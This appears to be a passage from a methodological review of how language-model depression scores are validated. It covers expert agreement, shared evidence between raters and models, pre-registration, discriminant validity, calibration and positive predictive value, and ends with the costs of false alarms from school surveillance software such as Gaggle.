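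Lenz and colleagues had much more material for each patient, but their clinicians still agreed on only 65.4% of judgements. That percentage is not corrected for chance, and with three options some agreement would arise by chance. Most of the clinicians were early in their careers. For the depressed patient, the clinicians matched the consensus of three experts on 79% of items on average, though individual clinicians ranged from 36% to 89%. GPT-5.1 matched it on 81%, using only the transcript.

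On 69 items across the three interviews, the clinicians' most common answer was wrong. The experts had considered 44 of these items impossible to assess, but the clinicians had marked 28 of them "absent" and 16 "present". They therefore ruled out symptoms without enough evidence more often than they inferred them, although the paper describes clinicians as tending to infer too many symptoms. Programs also rule out symptoms without enough evidence when they enter a zero for every symptom a diary doesn't mention.

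### Rating short passages

Agreement tends to be lower when raters see only a short excerpt. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues had three untrained crowd workers read each of 1,523 excerpts, about 100 words long, and judge how likely the speaker was to be depressed. The workers' agreement was 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters. Agreement on single symptoms was lower, averaging 0.12. The median of the three ratings correlated at only 0.29 with the speaker's PHQ-8 total.

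They contrast this with an earlier study in which three licensed psychologists diagnosed depression from people's writing and reached an alpha of 0.72. Training probably improves agreement, but it may not explain the whole gap because the two studies also used different kinds of text.

Even professionals find many short messages impossible to classify. In *Classifying depression severity in online chats through human-coded psycholinguistic analysis*, Zahit, Madihie and colleagues (2025) had five mental health professionals sort 4,000 chat messages into no depression, mild, moderate, severe or unknown. At least three of them chose "unknown" for 58% of the messages. For another 16%, no three raters chose the same label. For example, two raters labeled a message about feeling empty without someone as mild depression, two as unknown and one as no depression.

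Zahit and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.72 between raters as evidence of good reliability. This measure doesn't suit their labels, because "unknown" has no place in an order from none to severe. Kappa for the five categories would have been more informative. Reporting agreement separately for the messages that at least one rater considered depressed would also have helped, because much of the overall agreement may come from greetings and other neutral messages.

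### When experts and questionnaires disagree

Readers of the same text can agree closely with each other and less well with the writer. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2025) used essays in which people described whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks. Two psychology experts read 209 of these essays, marked excerpts that indicated each PHQ-9 symptom and estimated how severe each symptom was. If they found no excerpt for a symptom, they estimated its severity from the rest of the essay. GPT-4 followed the same procedure.

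| Comparison of total PHQ-9 scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 with each expert | 0.80 and 0.81 |
| GPT-4 with the writers' own answers | 0.70 |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other. But GPT-4 and the experts had read the same essays under the same instructions, so they lacked the same information. The gap between GPT-4's agreement with the experts and its agreement with the writers' own questionnaire answers was largest for suicidal thoughts, at 0.32. It was 0.20 for worthlessness or guilt, and less than 0.10 for tiredness, appetite and changes in movement. A writer may report suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire but leave them out of the essay. All the readers may then give a low score, and their agreement would not be evidence that the thoughts are absent.

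In other cases, the experts may have had reason to doubt the questionnaire. In *DepressLLM*, two psychiatrists, both co-authors, reviewed happy and distressing stories from 16 people whose PHQ-9 results the model had contradicted with high confidence. Both psychiatrists agreed with the model in 12 cases and disagreed with each other in the other four.

The psychiatrists suggested several reasons why people might have misreported their mood. Some may experience distress mainly as bodily symptoms, and others may be poorly aware of their own feelings. One participant, who seemed resigned, asked whether everyone was like this and may have thought their symptoms too ordinary to report.

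But the review is weak evidence that the model was right and the questionnaire wrong. It covered only the model's apparent errors, so it can't show how often the psychiatrists would have rejected the PHQ-9 result when the model agreed with it. The psychiatrists also commented on the model's explanations, which may have influenced them if they read these before forming their own opinion. In two of the 12 cases, the person scored 5 or 6 on the PHQ-9, where 5 was the lowest score counted as depressed, so the questionnaire and the psychiatrists disagreed only slightly.

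The psychiatrists may also have been judging people's histories rather than their last two weeks. In one case they considered the text insufficient for assessing mood, but accepted the model's classification of depression because the person had described a difficult childhood. Childhood adversity raises the risk of depression, but someone who experienced it can truthfully report no current symptoms. The psychiatrists also disagreed about past and present symptoms in one of the four disputed cases, which the first rated normal and the second severe. The first thought the model had treated past symptoms as current, while the second pointed out how often the person mentioned panic and depression.

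### What guarded writing hides

In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, Lho, Park and colleagues (2025) studied 1,064 psychiatric patients in South Korea who had completed 50 unfinished sentences about themselves, their families and other people. The researchers used GPT-4o to try to identify patients who scored in at least the moderate range on a self-report scale. They then looked closely at three patients, including two with depression that the model had failed to detect in what they wrote about themselves. One of these two wrote defensively and tried to present a positive self-image, while the other gave superficial answers.

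Two cases can't show how common this is, but both patients had reported their depression on the questionnaire, which is how the researchers knew about it. Lho and colleagues suggest that sentence completion may help defensive people reveal depressive thoughts, yet at least one patient here was more open on the questionnaire. A clinician reading the same sentences might have noticed the defensiveness, but would have needed to talk to the patient to learn the reason for it.

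## What agreement with experts can show, and the tests that go beyond it

If a program relies on keywords or shortcuts, its scores should conflict with experts' judgement, so researchers often treat agreement with experts as evidence that a score measures depression. The strength of that evidence depends on who the experts were, what they saw and which texts they rated.

### The argument from expert agreement

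The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts judge the writer's state, not the surface of the text.
2. Their ratings are independent of what the model reads and of the labels it learned from.
3. The texts in the test resemble those the model will meet in use.
4. The test contains enough cases where the misleading cue and the severity of depression come apart, such as a contented writer describing a brother's depression.
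5. A model that relied on the cue would therefore disagree with the experts, so close agreement shows that it doesn't.

Researchers can easily overlook the need for test cases in which depressive words don't match the severity of the writer's depression. For example, suppose experts judge the writers of 50 out of 100 essays to be depressed, and a program flags any essay that contains a depressive word. In 90 essays, the presence or absence of such a word matches the experts' judgment. Five depressed writers use no such word, and five writers who aren't depressed use one while writing about somebody else. The program agrees with the experts on 90% of the essays, for a kappa of 0.80.

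A second program classifies essays by meaning but gets ten wrong at random, five in each group. It also has 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.80. But the word counter gets all 90 easy essays right and all ten hard ones wrong, while the second program gets about 81 of the easy essays and nine of the hard ones right.

If a share *h* of the essays are hard cases, split evenly between depressed and other writers, the word counter's kappa is 1 − 2*h*. The same program therefore has a kappa of 0.80 when 10% of the essays are hard, 0.40 when 30% are, and zero when half are.

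Some studies make hard cases rare by the way they ask for text. Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, asked people whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks. Those who had were told to "write more and stronger words or phrases describing this". Anyone who follows that instruction, which diarists don't get, matches their vocabulary to the severity of their depression, and this should help even a crude word counter.

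### Ratings that share the model's evidence

Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured how a model's estimates are affected by reading the same answers that produced the reference label. In one sitting, they interviewed 110 people at a university about their life history, including work, relationships, health and coping, and then gave them a structured interview of ten yes/no questions about depressive symptoms and their effects. The reference label was the number of symptoms present. Language models estimated that number and PHQ-9 totals from the transcript of one interview or the other. The table gives the correlations.

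| Model | Interview score, from the structured interview | Interview score, from the life history | PHQ-9, from the structured interview | PHQ-9, from the life history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

A model has little to infer when it reads "yes" after a question about sleep. Li, Hussain and colleagues therefore regard the figures near 0.90 as a test of reliability, showing how well the model works as a second rater of the same answers. They include Ganesan's essays in this category because the essay question covered the same symptoms and the same two-week period as the PHQ-9.

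The drop from 0.90 to 0.57 isn't all due to copied answers, since a life history also contains less about the past two weeks. If the structured interview is much more informative than the life history, it should also predict the PHQ-9 questionnaire better. It didn't by ordinary correlation, but by rank correlation it kept a lead of 0.06 to 0.11 for all three models, so the claim that its advantage "collapses" is a little too strong. With 110 people, gaps of that size could be chance.

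Experts' ratings can share evidence with a model in less obvious ways. Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, trained a model on graduate students' ratings of how much support 600 people needed, from 1 (none) to 5 (potential crisis). The students had seen people's written answers and their age, gender and occupation. For 212 other people, two or three psychotherapists gave ratings after also seeing questionnaire scores, clinical history and ten weeks of follow-up. Both groups rated these 212 people, which allows a direct comparison:

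| Score | Correlation with students | Correlation with psychotherapists |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| PHQ-9 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The model looks much better than the PHQ-9 when the raters have read only the texts, and slightly worse when they have also seen the PHQ-9. As Wiebel and colleagues acknowledge, these patterns reflect the information each group of raters had and don't show that either measure is superior.

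They also write that the model's 0.82 exceeds the 0.78 agreement between two individual psychotherapists. But 0.82 is the model's correlation with the psychotherapists' average. Its correlations with the same two individuals were 0.77 and 0.73, so it agreed with each of them slightly less than they agreed with each other.

Wiebel and colleagues correct for disagreement among the psychotherapists, which raises the model's agreement with them from 0.82 to 0.96. They use the reliability of a single psychotherapist's ratings (0.73), although the average of two or three psychotherapists' ratings has a reliability of 0.84 to 0.89. Using these values gives a corrected figure of 0.87 to 0.89. Even this figure assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the psychotherapists', which is doubtful when both have read the same answers.

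Ratings from several experts are more likely to reflect the person's state, because individual rating habits partly cancel out. Adding experts can't remove an error they all make, such as taking a guarded writer's words at face value. Blinding helps keep the ratings independent of the model. At a minimum, the experts shouldn't know the model's score or the questionnaire total it learned to predict.

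Giving experts more information makes them better judges of the person but less independent of the model. One solution is to use two panels. The first reads only the text, and comparing its ratings with the model's can show whether the model rates text as well as a professional. The second interviews the writer without seeing the text, and comparing its ratings with the model's can show whether the text reveals the writer's state at all.

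### Registering a model before the test

If developers test many versions of a model and report the one that scores best on the test data, the model will look better than it is. In a sample of 145 people, the measured correlation typically differs from a true correlation of 0.70 by about 0.04. The best of 20 equally good models would score about 0.78 on average if their errors were independent. Versions of one model make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller.

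Pre-registration prevents this. Researchers develop a model on one set of people, then publicly record the finished model, their hypotheses and the result that would count as success. They then test the model on a different set of people. This makes the agreement figure more trustworthy, but it doesn't make any of the argument's four premises more secure.

Gu and colleagues, a team led from Lund University, trained models on 963 people recruited online in August 2020. They registered the models and predicted correlations above 0.50 with the matching questionnaires. In January 2024 they tested the models on 145 new people. Across four ways of answering and four questionnaires on depression and worry, the correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.79. On average they were 0.02 higher than the estimates from the development data, so there was no sign that the earlier results had been inflated.

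| How people answered | PHQ-9, development | PHQ-9, new people | GAD-7 (anxiety), new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose words from a list | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Wrote single words | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Wrote phrases | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Wrote a paragraph | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

When the test was agreement with a questionnaire, choosing from a list of 31 words did at least as well as writing a paragraph. That isn't very surprising, since ticking "lonely" or "hopeful" is close to filling in a questionnaire. However, PHQ-9 scores predicted from paragraphs correlated more strongly with the number of healthcare visits for mental health in the past year (0.32) than those predicted from chosen words (0.27). Most such differences weren't statistically significant, but they show why one criterion shouldn't decide which format is best.

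*Developing and Validating Language-Based Assessments for Mental Health* (Gu, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the Lund group, also compares models with expert ratings. Its models of suicidality were trained on 641 people, registered, and then tested on 150 others. Using answers about suicidality, self-harm, depression, anxiety and general mental health, the model reached a correlation of 0.70 with expert ratings. Answers to the suicidality question alone gave 0.57, and demographic information gave 0.26. For self-harm, the corresponding correlations were 0.68, 0.65 and 0.30.

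The experts based their ratings on what participants repeatedly reported about themselves over ten weeks, so someone who concealed suicidal thoughts throughout could mislead both the experts and the model. Gu notes that the ratings are also no substitute for outcomes such as attempts or hospital admissions. The gain from 0.57 to 0.70 is hard to interpret, because answers about depression and anxiety may contain real evidence of suicide risk or may only help the model match the experts' impression of general distress.

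Registration also lets outsiders see when a plan changed. Wiebel and colleagues registered one statistical test for deciding which written answers to include, but switched to a more sensitive one. Under the new test, a question about depression entered the model with a P value of .049. It raised the correlation in the development data by only 0.01, so the change hardly matters to the result.

### Predicting depression without measuring it

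Gu and colleagues tested the model on new people, but recruited them through the same platform and asked them the same questions. The test therefore resembles actual use only if the model will be used in much the same way. Before use on diaries or a clinic's intake forms, the model would need external validation on that kind of text.

*From prediction to measurement* (Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues, 2026, working draft) gives a further reason for such tests. A model trained to reproduce questionnaire scores will use anything in the text that predicts them. Age, gender, income and education all affect how people write and are related to depression, so a model could learn to recognize them and agree well with self-report while partly measuring something other than depression. The paper compares this to adding gender as an item on a depression questionnaire, which might improve predictions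 of who has a diagnosis, because more women than men have one, even though gender isn't a symptom.

This argument rests on a causal view of validity, in which a test measures depression only if differences in depression cause differences in the test's results. Agreement with self-report can't establish that. The usual additional checks can't either, because a model that has learned to detect a writer's education may also predict sick leave without measuring depression. Plank and colleagues accept that a model may use clues such as education if the aim is only to find people at risk, but they object to interpreting its score as an amount of depression.

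Their main proposal is to train a model on one kind of text and test it on another. They also propose checking whether the model's internal representation resembles the content of a depression questionnaire, and testing whether its scores distinguish depression from anxiety and relate to diagnoses and healthcare use.

For comparison they use a method that never learns from anyone's score. It averages the embeddings of the BDI-II statements that express symptoms, giving **μ**₊, and scores a text with the embedding **t** by the cosine similarity

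cos(**t**, **μ**₊) = (**t** · **μ**₊) / (|**t**| |**μ**₊|).

An "anchored" version replaces **μ**₊ with **μ**₊ − **μ**₋, where **μ**₋ is the average of the statements that deny symptoms. Subtracting it should remove what both sets share, such as the formal style of a questionnaire. The method can't learn from the scores to use gender, though the embeddings may contain stereotypes.

The draft compares these methods on three collections of text. The first has answers from 500 online volunteers to a question about depression similar to Gu and colleagues' question. The second has posts by 80 Reddit users, and the third has answers by 601 German outpatients on therapy intake forms. The table shows correlations with self-reported depression. The trained models use ridge regression, a linear method that limits how much weight any one feature gets.

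| Scoring method | Prompted answers | Reddit posts | Intake forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on prompted answers | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Trained on Reddit posts | 0.44 | 0.15 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Trained on intake forms | 0.34 | 0.20 (n.s.) | 0.26 |
| Similarity to questionnaire | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Similarity, anchored | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

*n.s. = not significantly different from zero. Models trained and tested on the same collection were tested on people left out of training.*

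Plank and colleagues write that the model trained on prompted answers had no detectable loss of performance in the other collections, meaning that it did about as well there as the questionnaire-based method. But its own correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.19, which is less than 4% of shared variation. Most of that drop probably comes from the forms, which asked about things like stress and how the person's problems had developed, because even a model trained on them reached only 0.26. A clinic that relied on the 0.69 would still overestimate how well the tool would work on such forms.

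Plank and colleagues call successful transfer to new texts necessary for measurement but not sufficient, since a clue such as education can carry over too. But they also accept that people may express depression differently in different settings. If so, a measure that is valid in one setting could fail in another, and transfer isn't necessary after all. Failure to transfer is therefore a reason to suspect that the model was measuring the wrong thing, but doesn't prove it.

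This is why the researchers also look inside the models. Another regression method, trained on the prompted answers, learned a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.66 to the anchored questionnaire direction. Most other pairs of learned and questionnaire directions had similarities of only 0.10 to 0.17. The 0.66 similarity is decent evidence that the model learned something close to the content of the BDI-II. But its training texts were answers to a direct question about depression, so the result gives little evidence about models trained on diaries.

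The results for outside criteria were mixed. Outpatients whose main diagnosis was depression scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the ridge model than other outpatients. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, a random patient from the depressed group would outscore a random patient from the other group about 63% of the time. Patients on sick leave scored no higher than those able to work.

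### Hard cases and simple baselines

Cues may still be correlated with severity in a new source. The direct remedy is to collect texts in which they don't match. Researchers could search for texts where a word counter and a questionnaire give opposite results, have blinded experts rate them, and report the model's results on them separately. DECK creates such texts artificially by adding sentences, which has the advantage that the intended change is known.

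A set of hard cases needs to be reasonably large. Getting 9 of 10 right is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, while getting 36 of 40 right narrows the range to between 76% and 97%. Developers also shouldn't choose the cases by looking for their own model's errors or successes, because either choice would partly determine the result. And since hard cases are deliberately overrepresented, accuracy on them can't be taken as accuracy in ordinary use.

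A simple baseline takes less work and tests whether the existing sample can distinguish a keyword counter from a more sophisticated model. If the counter agrees with the experts almost as well as the sophisticated model does, agreement in that sample can't show that the sophisticated model does more than count keywords. The baseline has to test the specific shortcut that is suspected, though. Ma's age-and-gender baseline showed that age and gender could account for most of the apparent success of narrative ratings. Gu's demographic model reached only 0.26, so age and gender are unlikely to explain the 0.70 for suicidality, but this doesn't show whether counting words would have done as well.

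Wiebel and colleagues did compare embeddings with simpler word-based methods. One baseline weighted words by how distinctive they were, and another combined LIWC categories with a suicide dictionary that accounted for negation. Embeddings had only a modest advantage over these methods when all four written answers were available, but a substantial one when only the answer about general mental health was used. When people are asked directly about suicidal thoughts, the words they use are enough to predict most of what the psychotherapists would conclude, so keywords seldom mislead about severity. Answers to an open question require more interpretation, and diary entries presumably require more still.

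### Depression or general distress

A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of depression, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of other things. Discriminant validity is harder to establish because depressed people are often anxious as well. In the sample of 963 people, PHQ-9 totals correlated at 0.82 with the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire.

Gu and colleagues found that using more text made this problem worse. When they combined all eight answers about depression and worry, predicted PHQ-9 scores correlated at 0.78 with the real ones, about as high as the questionnaire's reliability would allow. But the predicted depression and anxiety scores correlated with each other at 0.93, which made them almost interchangeable. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, a 2026 paper that assesses this study, therefore treats discriminant validity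 as an open question.

Scoring depression and anxiety from separate paragraphs may do little to distinguish them. When the depression score came from a paragraph about depression and the anxiety score from a paragraph about worry, the two correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.82 for the questionnaires. But the text scores were noisier, and noise lowers correlations. After correcting for how consistent each score was over two weeks, the correlations are about 0.95 for the paragraphs and 0.96 for the questionnaires.

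A stricter test is to predict whether someone is more depressed than anxious, relative to other people. Predictions from the two paragraphs together had a correlation of only 0.14 with this difference, compared with 0.37 for words chosen from the lists. *Question-based computational language approach outperform ratings scale* (Tabesh, Mirström and colleagues, 2025), however, reports that open-ended questions distinguish anxiety from depression better than rating scales do.

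The evidence is weaker for prompted language models. Only 4% of Lin's 880 automated raters correlated significantly more strongly with depression than with the severity of post-traumatic stress. But scores on the depression and post-traumatic stress questionnaires correlated at 0.84, so a difference would have been hard to detect even for an excellent depression rater. The results for people below the depression cutoff are more informative. Those with more trauma symptoms were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 totals predicted. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in 86 new interviews. Talkative participants were also flagged more often.

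These results suggest that the sample matters as much as the model. Among the outpatients in Plank's data, depression and anxiety correlated at only 0.50, and the ridge model's predictions correlated at 0.19 with depression and 0.03 with anxiety. A good test of discriminant validity needs to include people who are anxious, grieving or traumatized but not depressed. These are hard cases too, because their distress is a misleading cue.

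### Stability on retesting

A score that changes when nothing about the person has changed can't be measuring depression well. In Gu's study, the depression scores from text had retest correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 over two weeks, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for the questionnaires. Real changes in people's depression can't explain the gap, because the questionnaires covered the same two weeks. Much of it probably comes from what people happened to write each time.

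High stability would not have ruled out that the score relied on misleading cues. A score based entirely on the writer's gender would have a nearly perfect retest correlation. Retesting therefore doesn't establish any premise of the argument from expert agreement, though an unstable score can't closely match anyone's ratings.

Lin measured two kinds of consistency. His raters scored eight symptoms each, and their internal consistency (how strongly the eight scores went together) was high, with a median of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. But it was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.02. A model can score all eight symptoms too high or too low for the same person, and the scores will still go together. Consistency when the instructions were reworded was more informative, with a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy. It was mainly useful for spotting bad raters, since choosing each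 model's most consistent setup worked no better than a sensible default.

### Three criteria for the same diaries

*Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries* (2026) combines several of these tests. In the study, 108 people recorded short video diaries for two to three weeks, and language models rated depression from the transcripts. The participants also reported their depression, mood and stress every day and had a clinical interview at the start.

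Averaged over the days, the models' ratings correlated at 0.61 with self-reported depression (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.75) and at 0.53 with severity in the clinical interview (0.35 to 0.68). Because the interview was separate from the diaries, the comparison with it is much more independent than scoring an interview from its own transcript. Forty-five per cent of the participants were in outpatient treatment and the rest were not, and this wide range of severity makes high correlations easier to obtain than within a clinic.

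The study also followed changes within each person. On days when people reported being more depressed than usual, the models tended to give higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.45. This is good evidence against some of the confounding that worries Plank and colleagues. Gender, education and habitual ways of speaking don't change from day to day, so they can't produce a correlation across one person's days. A cue that varies daily, such as mentioning a therapy appointment, could still produce one.

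The third criterion was daily functioning. The model's ratings were related to the functioning measures in nearly the same pattern as people's own reports. The two patterns correlated at 0.98 within people and 0.94 between people. These correlations compare only the shape of the patterns, so they would be just as high if all the model's associations were half as large. They also can't show that the ratings are specific to depression, because general distress might produce a similar pattern.

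The most useful result may be that the model's ratings added information beyond self-report. With self-reported depression held constant, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with interview severity 0.33 standard deviations higher (0.07 to 0.58). The interval is wide, but it excludes zero, which is roughly what we would expect if the model only reproduced the questionnaire.

### What studies are asked to report

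Low (2024) observes in *Text Psychometrics* that researchers would never publish a questionnaire without testing its reliability and validity, yet normally skip these tests when they use language models for psychological measurement. Reporting standards are meant to show readers when such tests are missing.

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies of clinical prediction models, covers much of the information needed to judge a claim based on agreement with experts. Its items include where the data came from, how the outcome was assessed, who the assessors were if the outcome required judgement, whether they were blinded, whether the study was registered, and whether others can obtain the data and code. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, adapts the checklist to large language models and adds details such as the model version, the prompts, and the number, background and agreement of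 any human annotators.

Other checklists cover narrower parts of a study. Wiebel and colleagues completed GUIDE-LLM, which covers the use of language models, and followed LEADING, which covers expert assessments based on information collected over time. They reported exactly what each group of raters had seen, so readers can tell that the two benchmarks weren't independent.

Many studies omit far more basic information. Most of those in Fisher's review didn't report enough to calculate balanced accuracy. A study could also follow these checklists fully and still be unsound, because they require only disclosure. A team can satisfy the item on blinding by stating that its experts weren't blinded, and no item requires a study to include any hard cases.

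## From a score to a decision about a person

A score can pass every validity test and still be wrong about most of the people it flags if depression is rare among the people scored. The harm from these errors depends on what someone does with the result.

### Why most positive results can be wrong

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of other people whom it clears. Suppose both are 85%. If half of the 1,000 people in a test set are depressed, the test gives 425 true alarms and 75 false ones, so a positive result is right 85% of the time. In a population where 8% are depressed, the same test gives these results:

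| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 68 | 138 | 206 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 782 | 794 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Now only 68 of the 206 positive results are right, or 33%. This share is the positive predictive value:

PPV = *Se* × *π* / [*Se* × *π* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *π*)],

where *Se* is sensitivity, *Sp* is specificity and *π* is the base rate, the share of people who are depressed. Negative results are right 98.5% of the time, but calling everybody healthy would already be right for 92% of people.

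An accuracy of 85% is realistic. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Among language models that assess depression and anxiety, sensitivity ranged from 84% to 93% and specificity from 80% to 96%. With a base rate of 8%, the two lowest values together would give a predictive value of 27%, and the two highest 67%. Almost all of that gain comes from specificity, because there are so many more healthy people to flag by mistake. Raising only sensitivity would increase the predictive value to 29%, while raising only specificity would increase it to 65%.

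Predicting depression years ahead is harder still. In *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used essays that British children wrote at 11 to predict which of them would be among the 6.9% who reported probable depressive symptoms at 23. The best model used only six facts about each child, such as sex, cognitive ability and teachers' ratings of behaviour. Its AUC was 0.737, but only about 19% of its flags were correct, averaged over all thresholds for flagging a child. For the models that used the essays, the figure was between 10% and 15%.

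Researchers can't calculate a predictive value from a dataset they deliberately filled with suicidal posts. *Beyond the Flag* acknowledges this about its own collection, which comes entirely from crisis forums, and recommends measuring precision for a fixed number of alerts. If a counselling team can read 50 texts a week, the useful figure is how many of the 50 highest-scoring texts from ordinary traffic come from someone in danger.

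### When a probability of 85% means 33%

Many models return a probability instead of a label. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 30 of every 100 people with a predicted probability of 30% are depressed. A model can rank people well without being well calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would make it badly calibrated but leave its AUC unchanged.

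Depressed writers are usually a minority, so developers often balance the training data by duplicating depressed examples, creating artificial ones or discarding some of the others. The model then learns from data in which half of all writers are depressed. If only the proportions differ between training and use, the correction is

odds in use = odds from the balanced model × *π* / (1 − *π*).

A prediction of 85% corresponds to odds of 5.67. Multiplying these by 0.08/0.92 gives odds of 0.49, or a 33% probability, the same fall as in the screening example. A prediction of 50% becomes 8%, so someone who appears borderline from the model's score is no more likely to be depressed than anyone else in the population.

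*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of balancing on ten medical datasets with 605,842 patients, none of them about depression. Balancing lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. For comparison, predicting 8% for everyone in a population where 8% are depressed gives a Brier score of 0.074. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the damage grew steadily as developers added more minority examples.

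Developers can detect more depressed people by lowering the threshold instead of balancing the training data. With a base rate of 8%, a calibrated model with a threshold of 8% flags the same people as its balanced counterpart with a threshold of 50%, and the calibrated model's probabilities remain usable. Balancing the data and correcting the probabilities afterwards is less dependable. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of one popular balancing method, describes simulations in which recalibration could not always correct the distorted probabilities.

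Models can be badly calibrated for other reasons too. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* reports that its models ranked users well but systematically overestimated their chance of seeking help. In the data, 12.1% of users sought help, and the paper attributes the overestimation to this low rate and the lack of a calibration step. A low rate alone wouldn't normally cause overestimation, since a model trained on unaltered data can learn that an outcome is rare.

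Calibration also has to be accurate enough for the setting where the model is used. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) reports an average gap of four percentage points between predicted and actual frequencies. That gap is minor for a patient with a predicted probability of 60%, but it is half the base rate in a population where 8% are depressed. Calibration that is good on average can still be poor for particular groups, because depression affects some groups' word use differently.

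A clinic or school could recalibrate a tool on local people whose depression status it knows. Lin tested this with samples as small as 40 people. But with a base rate of 8%, a random sample of 40 would contain about three depressed people, far too few to set a threshold reliably.

### Three uses and their costs

With 68 true alarms and 138 false ones, acting on every flag does more good than harm if helping one depressed person is worth slightly more than twice the harm of one false alarm. Whether it is depends on the action:

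| Use of the score | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case | Is a peak-driven score acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to a questionnaire | A few minutes and perhaps some worry | The person gets no invitation, but can still seek help | Yes |
| Alert to a school or employer | Lost privacy, and possibly discipline or stigma | Staff may take the lack of an alert as reassurance | No |
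| Urgent safety response | A police visit or forced hospital stay | Possibly a death | Only to prompt immediate reading by a person |

Errors in a peak-driven score matter least when the score is used only to invite people to complete a questionnaire, because the questionnaire removes many of them. If the questionnaire also has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% and its errors are unrelated to the software's, 58 depressed people and 21 others would remain flagged, so 74% of the positive results would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, since someone who exaggerates or hides distress in writing may do the same on a questionnaire.

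An alert to a school or employer discloses possible depression to someone with power over the writer, and the writer can't undo the disclosure if the alert is wrong. A score based on peak passages is particularly unsuitable for such alerts because false alarms become more likely the more a person writes. An employer also has less reason than a clinic to know about an employee's depression.

In an emergency, a missed case and a false alarm can both be serious, so neither a very low nor a very high threshold is satisfactory. One alarming passage is a good reason for a trained person to read the text within minutes, but it isn't enough to justify sending the police.

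### Software that scans pupils' writing

About 1,500 American school districts already use Gaggle, which monitors some 6 million pupils, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). Its algorithm scans what pupils write and search for on school devices and accounts, at any hour. When it detects possible self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the matter may be serious.

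This software detects signs of danger and doesn't measure how severe depression is. It may never flag a pupil who has barely slept or enjoyed anything for months, and it may produce several alerts about fiction written by a pupil who isn't depressed.

In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle's software sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that school officials considered almost two thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework. One pupil said she was flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The counts cover every kind of alert, including nudity and violence, so they don't give a predictive value for self-harm, nor do they show how many pupils in danger the software missed. School officials have said the software detected dozens of imminent threats of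 suicide or violence.

In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide. About 2,200 pupils, a tenth of the district's enrolment, had some kind of alert within a year. A system can flag that share of pupils even if it makes very few errors per document. If each pupil writes 500 documents and messages a year and 0.02% of them cause a false alarm, about 10% of pupils will have at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors.

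The consequences range from a conversation to a hospital stay:

- **Help.** A Vancouver counsellor said the alerts were good for catching suicide risk and self-harm, and that families often hadn't known about the problem. Another counsellor valued even milder alerts as a chance to meet a pupil.
- **Exposure.** At least six Vancouver pupils may have been outed to school officials through writing about their sexuality or gender. The district also accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents.
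- **Police visits.** Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* quotes a New York Times account of police questioning a girl at home at night. The alarming words came from a poem she had written years earlier.
- **Involuntary hospitalization.** In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases under a state law that permits involuntary mental health examinations. Lurye doesn't report how many of these pupils were in danger.

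The best-known disciplinary cases concern threats to others, not self-harm. Lurye describes the arrest of a 13-year-old in Tennessee over a joke in a chat. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, describes an Arizona pupil whose school suspended him for typing a joke about a shooting into an email, although he deleted the joke and never sent the email. Anyone who relies on a tool that captures deleted drafts is treating words the writer rejected as evidence of what the writer means.

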